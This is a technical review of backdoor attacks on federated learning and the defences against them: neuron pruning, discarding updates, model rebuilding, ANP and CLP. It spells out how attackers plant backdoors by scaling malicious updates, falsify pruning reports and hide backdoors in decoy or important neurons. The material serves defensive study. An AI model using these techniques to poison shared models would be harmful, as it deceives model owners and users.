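# Removing a backdoor from a federated model: pruning neurons, discarding suspicious updates, or rebuilding the model

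## How a backdoor enters a federated model, and where a defender can act

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phones or banks. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the model's weights. A central server averages these changes into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), motivated by the photos and typed messages on people's phones. Cao, Jia and colleagues note in *FedRecover* (2022) that Google now uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

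A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose whenever a trigger appears in the input. On other inputs the model behaves normally. The trigger may be a small pattern of pixels or something in the scene itself. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds while its overall accuracy held up. Federated learning makes it easy to insert a backdoor because whoever controls a client contributes directly to the model's weights. The defender has three main remedies: setting chosen neurons of the trained model to zero (pruning), leaving a suspicious client's change out of the average (discarding), and rebuilding the model without the malicious clients.

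### One round of training

At the start of round *t* the server holds the weights $w_t$. It picks a random subset of the clients and sends them these weights. Client *k* trains for a few passes over its own $n_k$ examples, subtracts $w_t$ from the weights it ends up with, and returns the difference $\Delta_k$, the client update. The server then takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

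The sum runs over the clients in the round, and *n* is the number of examples they hold between them. This is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. A client with twice the data has twice the say, which is sensible among honest clients and risky otherwise, since an attacker can simply claim a large dataset. Two of the works that matter most here therefore give all *N* clients in a round the same weight: Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, who prune federated models, and Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of federated attacks and defences. The formula becomes

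$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

One person's photos are not a random sample of everybody's photos. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that the distribution differs from client to client. McMahan and colleagues note that if examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's loss, the quantity that training reduces, would equal the overall loss on average. With non-IID data, a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. Honest updates therefore differ from one another, sometimes a lot, which makes a malicious update harder to spot.

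Experimenters usually create this unevenness artificially, by dividing a standard dataset among simulated clients according to a Dirichlet distribution. The smaller the distribution's parameter α, the more uneven the shares. Dao and colleagues found values from 0.2 to 0.9 in earlier papers and settled on 0.5. They also used naturally divided data, such as FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters split by writer among 3,550 clients. Results on "non-IID data" from two papers may therefore come from problems of quite different difficulty.

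### How the backdoor gets in

In the usual threat model, the attacker completely controls one or a few clients, including their data, training and the updates they send. The attacker does not control the server, the averaging rule or the other clients. The attacker wants a model that works well on its ordinary task but gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. Cao and colleagues contrast this with untargeted poisoning, which raises the error rate on inputs of every kind.

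The plain method is to poison the local data. The malicious client adds training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, keeps correctly labelled examples beside them, and trains. Averaging then dilutes the result. Take ten clients with equal weight and follow a single number in the model, one connection whose weight has to rise by 1.0 before the trigger works. (A real backdoor involves many weights, but the average treats each of them the same way.) Training is nearly finished, so the nine honest clients hardly move this weight, and their updates to it add up to −0.05. The malicious client sends +1.0. The server computes

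(1.0 − 0.05) / 10 = 0.095,

less than a tenth of what the backdoor needs, and later rounds of honest training may wear even that away. Now let the malicious client multiply its update by ten before sending it. The server computes

(10 − 0.05) / 10 = 0.995,

and the backdoor is in place after one round.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. One malicious client in one round raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without reducing its accuracy on the main task. An attacker using model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as one who only poisoned data with 20%. The calculation is most accurate late in training, when the honest updates roughly cancel out. Wu and colleagues found that the honest updates did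 not cancel out in their runs, so they replaced the factor *N* with an adjustable one between 1 and *N*, which had to be higher when the clients' data were more alike.

An update ten times the normal size is also easy to notice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement the less realistic threat because it assumes a more powerful attacker and is harder to carry out in a deployed system, whereas gradual poisoning over several rounds needs no privileged access to the training process. Dilution is weak protection against an attacker who takes part repeatedly. Dao and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the clients and a window of 300 rounds. The server chose clients at random, and the malicious ones poisoned their data without enlarging their updates. Under plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10, a fixed pixel trigger worked on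 58.2% of attempts, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the window. The figure was 99.4% when the attacker instead sent enlarged updates in a single round.

A defender also can't count on honest training to remove the backdoor. Honest training continued for 300 rounds after the repeated attack stopped, and the trigger kept working more than half the time for 263 of those rounds on CIFAR-10 and 48 on FEMNIST. Waiting can weaken a backdoor, but how long that takes depends on the task and, in the same benchmark, on how large a step the server takes in each round.

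A backdoor can also come from poisoned examples scattered thinly over many clients, rather than from a few bad clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studies this case in language models that clients jointly train to follow instructions. Each client's update looks normal, so there may be no small set of clients whose updates a defender could discard or leave out when rebuilding the model.

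### What the server cannot see

A defender cannot inspect the clients' training data for signs of a backdoor, because federated learning is designed to keep those data on the client. Testing the finished model on ordinary held-out examples does not help much either, since a backdoored model is designed to behave normally on them.

The defender is left with the updates. These can reveal information about the data used to compute them, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the combined update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server then can't detect a malicious update in the sum or identify who sent it. Work on filtering therefore generally has to assume that secure aggregation is not in use. Dao and colleagues, for example, let the server see every individual update but give it no clean data of its own, arguing that holding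 such data would go against the privacy that federated learning promises.

The remedies differ in how much of this privacy they give up. A server cannot discard one client's update unless it can see that update separately. FedRecover gives up more privacy because it also stores updates from past rounds, whereas McMahan and colleagues had listed as an advantage of their method that updates need not be stored once applied. The pruning protocol of Wu and colleagues does not need individual weight updates, but it does need clients to report which neurons their data activate, and malicious clients can falsify those reports.

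### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe the state of a model that may contain a backdoor. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class the model assigns to input *x*, *y* for the true class, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $y_t$ for the attacker's target class. In the notation of *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026),

- clean accuracy = $P[\hat{y}(x) = y]$, the accuracy on ordinary test inputs, also called main-task accuracy;
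- attack success rate (ASR) = $P[\hat{y}(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t]$, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, leaving out inputs that truly belong there.

The exclusion matters because if the target is "bird" and a tenth of the test images are birds, a model without a backdoor will correctly label about a tenth of the triggered images "bird". Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not exclude the birds, and they report this 10% rate for a poisoning attack that had failed completely.

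Clean accuracy and ASR each mean little on their own. Suppose that, on a ten-class task, model A picks classes at random, so its clean accuracy and ASR are both 10%, while model B has a clean accuracy of 92% and an ASR of 97%. A looks better on ASR and B on clean accuracy, but nobody should deploy either. A model that always answered "frog" would even have an ASR of zero, as long as the attacker's target was a different class.

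Model A has real counterparts. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate backdoor removal, counted a removal as successful when ASR fell to 5% or less and clean accuracy stayed within 20 points of its value before the repair. The accuracy condition ruled out 48 runs of reconstructive neuron pruning in which ASR had dropped below the threshold only because the method had destroyed the model. Twenty points is a generous allowance, though, and a model can lose a good deal of accuracy and still meet it.

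A successful removal does not have to bring ASR to zero, because clean models make mistakes too. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) trained models on clean labels and then tested them on triggered images. The models classified 0.1% of trucks as deer and 6.1% of dogs as cats. An ASR of 6% is therefore normal for dogs classified as cats, but would suggest a backdoor remains if trucks were classified as deer at that rate. A clean model's ASR can be far higher when an attacker has optimised the trigger against the model. Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 for one such trigger before any poisoning. Removing a backdoor would not lower that rate, because the trigger exploits features the model learned from clean data.

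### Where a defender can act

Surveys commonly sort defences by whether they act before, during or after the server's averaging step. *FAROS* (2026) and *Defending the Edge* (2025) both distinguish filtering updates before averaging, using averaging rules that resist outliers, and repairing the global model afterwards. Discarding suspicious updates belongs to the first group and pruning neurons to the third. Rebuilding the model fits this scheme badly because it repeats the training.

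Suppose training runs for 1,000 rounds and a malicious client starts poisoning its updates in round 400. To keep the backdoor out by discarding updates, the server has to catch the client's update in round 400 and in every later round the client joins. If the filter misses one, the server averages it into the model, and filtering later updates can't remove it.

A defender can wait until round 1,000 to prune, because pruning works on the finished weights and doesn't require knowing who attacked or when. But the defender must find the backdoor inside the model, usually with the help of some clean data, which *Defending the Edge* notes may be unavailable in privacy-sensitive deployments.

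Rebuilding starts after the malicious clients have been identified, which may happen during training or after the model's release. Cao and colleagues explain that identification tends to come late because detection methods need enough updates to be reliable, and by then the model is often already poisoned. The server cannot return to the weights from just before the attack because it does not know when the attack began. Instead, it starts from a fresh model and reruns the rounds with the remaining clients. Train-from-scratch has these clients compute every update again, while FedRecover spares them most of that work by estimating their updates from the stored ones.

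Of the three approaches, only pruning also applies directly to models that one organisation trains centrally on a single dataset, where there are no client updates to discard. Pruning against backdoors began in this central setting with a 2018 method called Fine-Pruning, and much of the evidence on how well pruning works comes from there. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences act on a model after training. A central defender typically has a trusted set of clean examples, which a federated server often lacks, so good results in one setting may not hold in the other.

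The literature uses "adaptive" in two unrelated senses, one for defences and one for attackers. An adaptive defence sets its own targets or extent from measurements on the model at hand. In the defence of Wu and colleagues, for example, the server prunes neurons until accuracy on a small validation set falls below a threshold, instead of removing a fixed share. An "adaptive attacker" knows which defence is in use and shapes the attack to get past it, for instance by making a malicious update resemble honest ones. "Informed attacker" is a clearer name. An adaptive defence won't necessarily resist an informed attacker better than a fixed one does. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test their defences against informed attackers, so a low attack success rate in a published table usually measures performance against an attacker who did not know the defence.

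## Pruning dormant neurons from the trained model

Pruning doesn't depend on knowing who planted the backdoor, so it avoids the risk of rejecting honest clients by mistake. *FedSurrogate* (2026) links the high false-positive rates of existing detection-based defences to non-IID data. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) mentions that wrongly rejected clients can suffer damaged reputations, lost payments and exclusion from later work.

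A server that prunes can keep every honest update in the average and has to assume less about how attackers behave during training. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), excluding clients relies on malicious clients behaving similarly in each round or on honest clients having similar data. In principle, pruning could also help when the backdoor can't be traced to a small group of clients.

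Pruning relies on the assumption that the backdoor sits in dormant neurons, which clean inputs activate only rarely or weakly. If so, a defender can set those neurons to zero with little loss of performance on clean inputs.

### Fine-Pruning

The idea comes from centralised training. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) considered a user who pays an outside firm to train a neural network, worries that the firm has planted a backdoor, and has some clean, labelled examples that the firm has never seen. Gu and colleagues had already found that triggered images activate neurons that are inactive on clean images, which suggests that the backdoor occupies spare capacity in the network. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the clean examples through the network, recorded each neuron's average activation (the size of its output), and removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least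 active. They measured accuracy on clean examples after each removal and stopped once it had fallen too far.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that are large wherever the filter's pattern appears. In this literature, "pruning a neuron" usually means removing one channel.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three backdoored networks. The first recognised faces, and identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. The second recognised spoken digits, and was off by one whenever the recording contained a certain noise. The third misread any traffic sign with a Post-it note on it. Pruning went through roughly the same phases in each network. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing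 them changed nothing. The next ones responded only to the trigger, and removing them made the attack success rate collapse while clean accuracy held. Pruning then removed neurons that the network used for clean inputs, and accuracy began to fall.

The collapse in ASR came only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had gone. A defender can't see it happen, since that would require knowing the trigger, and so has to prune as far as clean accuracy allows. When Liu and colleagues stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (Any wrong answer counted as a success for the traffic-sign attacker, which makes that attack harder to suppress.)

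They then designed a "pruning-aware" attack against their own defence. The attacker prunes the network, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restores the removed neurons as decoys, adjusted to stay inactive on clean inputs. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first removes the decoys before reaching the backdoor. On the speech network, lowering the attack success rate to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before the attack was adapted.

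They responded by fine-tuning the pruned network, which means training it a little further on clean examples. Fine-tuning without pruning is unreliable against an ordinary backdoor, because training adjusts only the weights of neurons that some example activates, and clean examples don't activate the backdoor's neurons. On the speech network, fine-tuning alone reduced ASR from 77% to 44%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced it to 2%. Fine-tuning is effective against the pruning-aware attacker, where pruning is not, because that backdoor shares its neurons with clean inputs, so training on clean examples changes the weights it depends on. The combination reduced that attacker's ASR to zero on faces and speech and to 37% on traffic signs. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 points in any test.

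### Asking the clients which neurons are dormant

Those results depend on clean data, both to find the dormant neurons and to fine-tune the model afterwards. A federated server lacks such data, so Wu and colleagues had the clients measure the activations. According to the 2023 survey, this was the first defence to repair a federated model after averaging. The 2020 preprint by Wu and colleagues describes the protocol, and a later conference version by Wu, Yang and colleagues, *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, adds further experiments.

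The server sends the trained model to the clients. Client *i* runs its $n_i$ training images through the model and looks at the last convolutional layer, which has *C* channels. For each image it adds up all the numbers in a channel's grid, and it then averages these sums over its images. If $z_{k,h,w}(x)$ is the output of channel *k* at row *h* and column *w* for image *x*, the mean activation of the channel is

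$$a_k^i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{x}\sum_{h,w} z_{k,h,w}(x)$$

The client does not share these values because they might reveal something about its images, and because a malicious client could report an enormous value and dominate the average, as it can with an enlarged weight update. Wu and colleagues propose two substitutes for them.

In the ranking vote, each client sorts the channels by mean activation and sends their positions, say from 1 for the most dormant to *C* for the most active. The server averages the positions over the *N* clients,

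$$R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_k^i$$

and prunes the channel with the lowest average first.

In the majority vote, the server sends the clients a pruning rate, for example 40%. Each client votes 0 ("prune") for the 40% of channels with the lowest activation and 1 ("keep") for the rest. The server averages the votes and again prunes the channels with the lowest averages first. Rates between 30% and 70% worked well in the experiments, but if a good rate isn't known beforehand, finding one may take extra rounds of communication.

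Either way, the server prunes step by step, checking accuracy on a small validation set. In the preprint's MNIST experiments, the server stopped when accuracy dropped by more than 1% between two checks. A server without an adequate validation set can send the pruning order back to the clients and ask them what accuracy they get at different pruning rates. This takes another round and gives malicious clients a second chance to send false reports.

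### A small example

In one example, a layer has five channels and four clients train the model, the last of which is malicious. The backdoor is in channel E, so the malicious client ranks E as the most active channel.

| Channel | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Malicious client | Average rank | Average if the fourth client were truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 | 4.75 |
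| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

With truthful reports, the server would prune E first, then D, then C. The false report makes it prune D before E. Suppose accuracy starts at 98.0% and falls to 97.8% without D, 97.7% without D and E, and 95.9% without all three. Removing C lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, so the server restores C and stops. D and E stay pruned, as they would have with truthful reports.

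Now suppose that D is useful and removing it lowers accuracy from 98.0% to 96.7%. The server restores D and stops pruning before it reaches E, so the backdoor survives. If the malicious client had reported truthfully, the server would have removed E first. A false report therefore protects the backdoor when it moves a channel the model needs ahead of the backdoor's channel in the pruning order.

In a majority vote with a 40% pruning rate, each client votes to prune two channels. All three honest clients vote to prune E, two of them also choose D, and one chooses C. The malicious client votes to prune C and D. D and E then both have an average of 0.25, so the malicious client has moved E from first in the pruning order to a tie with D.

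### How far one client can move the result

In the example the malicious client moved E by exactly one place, from 1.25 to 2.25, and it couldn't have done more. By changing its own rank for a channel from 1 to *C*, a client changes the sum of the ranks by *C* − 1 and the average by

$$\frac{C-1}{N}$$

For 50 channels and 10 clients, this is 49/10 = 4.9 places. A vote can change only between 0 and 1, so one of *N* clients can change the average vote by at most 1/*N*, or 0.1 with ten clients.

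Wu and colleagues introduced the majority vote because they expected malicious rankings to have more influence in layers with more neurons. The possible shift does grow when measured in places, and with 500 channels one client in ten can change a channel's average rank by up to 49.9. But the scale grows with it. Average ranks run from 1 to *C* and average votes from 0 to 1, so under both systems one client in ten can move a channel by up to a tenth of the scale. Votes also produce more ties. Ten clients can produce only eleven different averages, so some channels in a layer of fifty must tie, and one dishonest vote can move a channel past all those tied with it.

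Neither method gives a lone attacker much influence when the honest clients agree. If nine clients rank a channel 1st of 50, as the most dormant, and the tenth ranks it 50th, its average rank is 5.9, and a server that removes 30 channels will still remove it.

Uneven data are a more serious difficulty. Wu and colleagues mostly gave each of ten clients images from only three of the ten classes, so on average three clients had images of any given class. If a channel responds only to sevens, the three clients with sevens vote to keep it and the other seven clients vote to prune it, so its share of votes to keep is 0.3. A backdoor channel that only one malicious client votes to keep has a share of 0.1 and is pruned first. With four malicious clients, the backdoor channel would have a share of 0.4, so the server would prune the channel for sevens before it, and the resulting loss of accuracy could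 end the pruning before the backdoor channel is removed. Few real channels respond to a single class, but a channel that looks dormant to most clients may still be necessary for the classes that other clients hold.

### What pruning achieved by itself

Wu and colleagues tested pruning on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten clients and a layer of 50 channels. The attacker's trigger was meant to make the model classify images of one digit as another, and the ASR was measured only on images of the first digit. The 18 pairs tested covered the digit 9 classified as each other digit and each other digit classified as 9. Before pruning, the ASR was above 99% for every pair.

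Pruning by ranking brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% for 5 of the 18 pairs, and pruning by majority vote did so for 7. Every success ended below 7% and every failure above 97%, although the server removed between 30 and 40 of the 50 channels in all cases. For the digit 1 disguised as 9, both methods removed 38 channels, but the ASR was 99.9% after ranking and 0.3% after voting, so a few different choices of channels near the cutoff can decide the outcome. With only one result per pair, 7 successes against 5 is weak evidence that voting is better, and Wu and colleagues describe the two methods' effects as almost identical.

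The effect of pruning also depended on the trigger's shape. In a separate test with 9 disguised as 1, pruning left the ASR at 96.9% or more for triggers of one, three, five and seven pixels, but reduced it to 2.3% for a nine-pixel trigger.

The stopping rule explains why so many backdoors survived. The server has no triggered images, so it can monitor only clean accuracy when deciding when to stop pruning. When the attacker disguised 9 as 2, the ASR fell before accuracy did, and the backdoor was gone by the time the server stopped. When the attacker disguised 9 as 0, accuracy fell first, probably because the backdoor used neurons that clean images also need. Further pruning would have removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy unacceptably.

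Limiting the accuracy lost between two checks does not limit the total lost. Averaged over the 18 ranking runs, clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.8%. In the worst run, with 3 disguised as 9, it fell from 97.2% to 90.6%, and the attack success rate was still 100%. The conference version's algorithm instead sets a minimum accuracy for the pruned model, which caps the total loss.

### Setting extreme weights to zero

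Since pruning failed so often, Wu and colleagues added another step. They argue that once the redundant channels have gone, more of the remaining neurons support the correct label than support the attacker's. The backdoor can then prevail only if a few neurons contribute very large values, which takes either extreme inputs or extreme weights. Normalising the inputs deals with the first possibility. For the second, the server computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the weights in the last convolutional layer and keeps only those weights *w* for which

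$$\mu - \Delta\sigma \;\le\; w \;\le\; \mu + \Delta\sigma$$

The server sets every weight outside the range μ ± Δσ to zero. For example, if μ is 0, σ is 0.05 and Δ is 3, the range runs from −0.15 to 0.15, and a weight of 0.4 becomes 0, not 0.15. The server starts with a large Δ and lowers it in small steps until validation accuracy falls below a threshold. If the server has its own validation set, the calculation uses no reports from clients, so malicious clients have little opportunity to interfere.

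This step lowered the ASR in cases where pruning had failed. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures in ten classes, pruning reduced the ASR below 12% for seven of nine target classes but left it at 93.6% and 87.7% for the other two. Zeroing the extreme weights brought those two down to 0.2% and 3.2%. The right Δ varies from model to model. With Δ fixed at 3 on MNIST, the ASR of a one-pixel trigger fell from 98.7% after pruning to 0.4%, while that of a three-pixel trigger fell only from 100% to 34.8%. Wu and colleagues say that choosing Δ for each model by watching its accuracy would have lowered the three-pixel trigger's ASR much further.

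The server could skip pruning if the network is small enough. Wu and colleagues trained a network with 8 channels in its first layer and 16 in its second on MNIST, and zeroing extreme weights alone cut the average ASR from over 99% to 3.2%, with clean accuracy at 98.2%. On a network with 20 and 50 channels, the same treatment left an average ASR of 42.5%, with results for individual pairs ranging from 0.3% to 99.2%. (The preprint says that the ASR on the larger network "will not decrease", but the later figures show that it does for some pairs.) They explain that a backdoor in a larger network can spread over many redundant neurons and work through their combined effect, without any one weight standing out. Pruning the redundant neurons therefore also makes the backdoor more dependent on extreme weights. Choosing a small network from the start is not a general solution, because nobody knows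 in advance how small a network can be for an unfamiliar task.

### Fine-tuning with the attackers still present

Pruning lowers accuracy, so Wu and colleagues propose an optional repair step after pruning and before zeroing extreme weights. The server sends the pruned model back to the clients, who train it on their own data and return updates as before. About ten rounds were usually enough. The procedure resembles the fine-tuning of Liu and colleagues, but the malicious clients take part in it because nobody has identified them, and they keep training on poisoned examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the ASR to a high level again. They rely on the final zeroing step to lower it.

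The table gives their averages over all attack targets, with clean accuracy first and ASR second.

| Dataset | Backdoored model | Pruning, then zeroing | Pruning, fine-tuning, then zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% / 99.7% | 94.4% / 8.4% | 96.9% / 4.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.1% / 99.7% | 82.5% / 1.9% | 86.4% / 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.4% / 87.6% | 71.1% / 13.0% | 71.5% / 32.7% |

On MNIST, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy and lowered the attack success rate (ASR). The accuracy gain was large for one pair, 9 disguised as 5, where pruning and zeroing had cut clean accuracy from 98.5% to 86.6% and fine-tuning brought it back up to 94.6%. The introductions to both versions of the paper claim an average ASR below 2% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only the Fashion-MNIST result without fine-tuning is that low.

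On Fashion-MNIST, the method without fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 99.7% to 1.9% but reduced clean accuracy by about 5.5 points. With fine-tuning, clean accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but the ASR ended at 6.4%. The better choice depends on how much harm a successful trigger would do.

The CIFAR-10 experiment was harder. Four of the ten clients were malicious and used a distributed backdoor attack, in which each attacker trains on one part of the trigger and the full trigger appears only at test time. They tried to get trucks classified as each of the other nine classes in turn. Pruning alone left an average ASR of 46.6%, and zeroing reduced it to 13.0%. Fine-tuning then gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy but raised the final ASR by almost 20 points. For trucks disguised as deer, the ASR was 3.3% after pruning alone and 49.1% after the whole procedure, including fine-tuning. Wu and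 colleagues write that zeroing returns the ASR to the level it would have had without fine-tuning. That holds for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10, where a server would have done better to skip fine-tuning.

It is also unclear which network produced the CIFAR-10 figures. The preprint describes a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, but the conference version reports the same results for VGG11, a standard image network.

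Research on centralised models suggests that the backdoor comes back so easily because pruning leaves part of it in place. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied several removal methods, including a later pruning method called ANP, to backdoored image classifiers. They then trained the cleaned models for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. The pruned models regained an ASR of roughly 82% on average, while models that had never contained a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training. Of the removal methods they first compared, only training on correctly labelled triggered images kept the ASR low after this retraining, but that method requires knowing the trigger. Min and colleagues then designed a method that uses a reconstructed trigger instead, and they report that it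 also kept the ASR low.

Malicious clients supply this kind of poisoned training during federated fine-tuning. The server would have to identify these clients before excluding them, and pruning was attractive because it avoided having to identify them.

### Attackers who expect the defence

Wu and colleagues considered two ways an attacker could evade pruning. It can falsify its ranking, as in the example above, or train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs need, like the pruning-aware attacker of Liu and colleagues. They report that neither made much difference when attackers were 10% of the clients, but they describe this result only in words. An attacker can also keep its own weights free of extreme values, but Wu and colleagues found that the backdoor then had to use dormant neurons, which pruning removed.

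They consider the pruning-aware attack nearly impossible in practice because the attacker would need to know which neurons the server will eventually prune. But the server reveals this when it sends out the pruned model for fine-tuning. A malicious client that takes part in the fine-tuning then trains its backdoor into the surviving neurons, which the server kept because the model needs them. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists the removal of dormant neurons among the defences against backdoors, but warns that pruning-aware attackers may weaken it.

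The ranking also becomes less trustworthy as the number of attackers grows. In the conference version's experiments, when more of the ten MNIST clients were attackers, their reports did more to protect the backdoor's neurons from pruning. The complete procedure still removed most of the backdoor's effect even when attackers outnumbered honest clients, which Wu and colleagues credit to the zeroing step. In another MNIST test, with 50 clients of whom 10% were malicious, whether the server picked 5 or 25 clients per training round made little difference.

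Pruning takes little time compared with training. Pruning by ranking needs one round of communication if the server has a validation set, and its running time hardly changed from MNIST to CIFAR-10, while training time rose steeply. Wu and colleagues also compared their method with Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model and then remove the backdoor. On MNIST, Neural Cleanse lowered the ASR slightly further, to 3.8% against 4.7%, but reduced accuracy more. On Fashion-MNIST, Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 94.7%.

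Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, ran the pruning protocol on CIFAR-10 with no attack, using a plain convolutional network and non-IID data. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 71.7% for ordinary FedAvg. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, it was 32.1%, compared with 37.8%. The 8.4-point loss on CIFAR-10 is several times what Wu and colleagues reported, though the two teams used different networks and divided the data differently. Fang and Chen also designed an attack that hides the backdoor in the weights least important to the normal task, and the backdoor survived the pruning.

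## Choosing what to prune, and how much, by other signals

Dormancy is a poor guide to which neurons carry a backdoor. Researchers working on centrally trained models have since found better ways to rank neurons, and some of their ideas are now used in federated learning. Deciding how much to prune has been harder, because the defender still can't measure the attack success rate.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

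A neuron that stays inactive on clean images may still be easy to activate. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Dongxian Wu and Wang (2021) tested this by altering the neurons of image classifiers instead of the images. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 1 + ξ, then searched for the values of δ and ξ between −ε and ε that most reduced accuracy on clean images.

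For the same ε, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network. Most of the misclassified images were assigned to the attacker's target class, although none carried a trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to the larger weights and biases, which can activate the backdoor's neurons without one.

Their method, ANP, removes the neurons that make a network vulnerable to such changes. It gives each of the *n* neurons a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's weights, and solves

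$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

*w* and *b* are the network's weights and biases, *L* is the loss on clean images, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by a single number for that neuron. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, so the second term has most of the influence.

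All masks start at 1. In each iteration, the algorithm takes a batch of clean images, draws random perturbations, and moves them one step in the direction that raises the loss. It then adjusts the masks to lower the combined loss. After 2,000 iterations, the defender zeroes the weights of every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged, without fine-tuning. The standard image network ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to fit the masks.

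On CIFAR-10, ANP lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 96.4 points over six attacks, and clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-Pruning, given the same 500 images, lowered ASR by 76.3 points and clean accuracy by 2.0. ANP's accuracy loss varied by attack, and was 3.5 points for BadNets, which uses a simple fixed pattern as its trigger.

The perturbations can be too weak or too strong. With ε at 0.1, a single step per iteration was too weak and left one attack with an ASR of 65.2%, while ten steps brought it down to 0.9%. With ε at 0.4, one step brought the ASR down to 0.5%, but ten steps left it at 31.3%, because strong perturbations make many neurons unrelated to the backdoor look sensitive too. Since a defender can't compare these success rates, Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings against a known attack and using the same ones against unknown attacks. They found the settings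 behaved consistently across the attacks they tried.

They also compared pruning a fixed fraction of neurons with pruning by a fixed mask threshold. A fraction that suited one network design didn't suit another. ResNet-18's ASR stayed high until 5% of its neurons were pruned, while the smaller MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy beyond 5%. With a mask threshold, any value from 0.2 to 0.5 gave high accuracy and a low ASR on all four designs they tested, although they had to halve ε for MobileNet-V2 because the masks otherwise failed to converge.

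### Channel Lipschitz Pruning

ANP still needs clean images, but Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, rank channels using only the model's weights. A trigger is a small change to an image that causes a large change in the output, so they reasoned that some channels must be unusually sensitive to changes in their input.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Computing it exactly for a deep network is difficult, but it has a simple upper bound. For channel *k* in layer *l*,

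$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\;\le\;\sigma(W_k^{(l)})\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

where $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the image to the channel's output, *W* stands for weights arranged as a matrix, and σ(*W*) is the matrix's spectral norm, the most it can stretch any input. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in layer *l*, so a defender only has to compare the norms $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$. The method, CLP, prunes channel *k* if

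$$\sigma(W_k^{(l)})>\mu^{(l)}+u\,s^{(l)}$$

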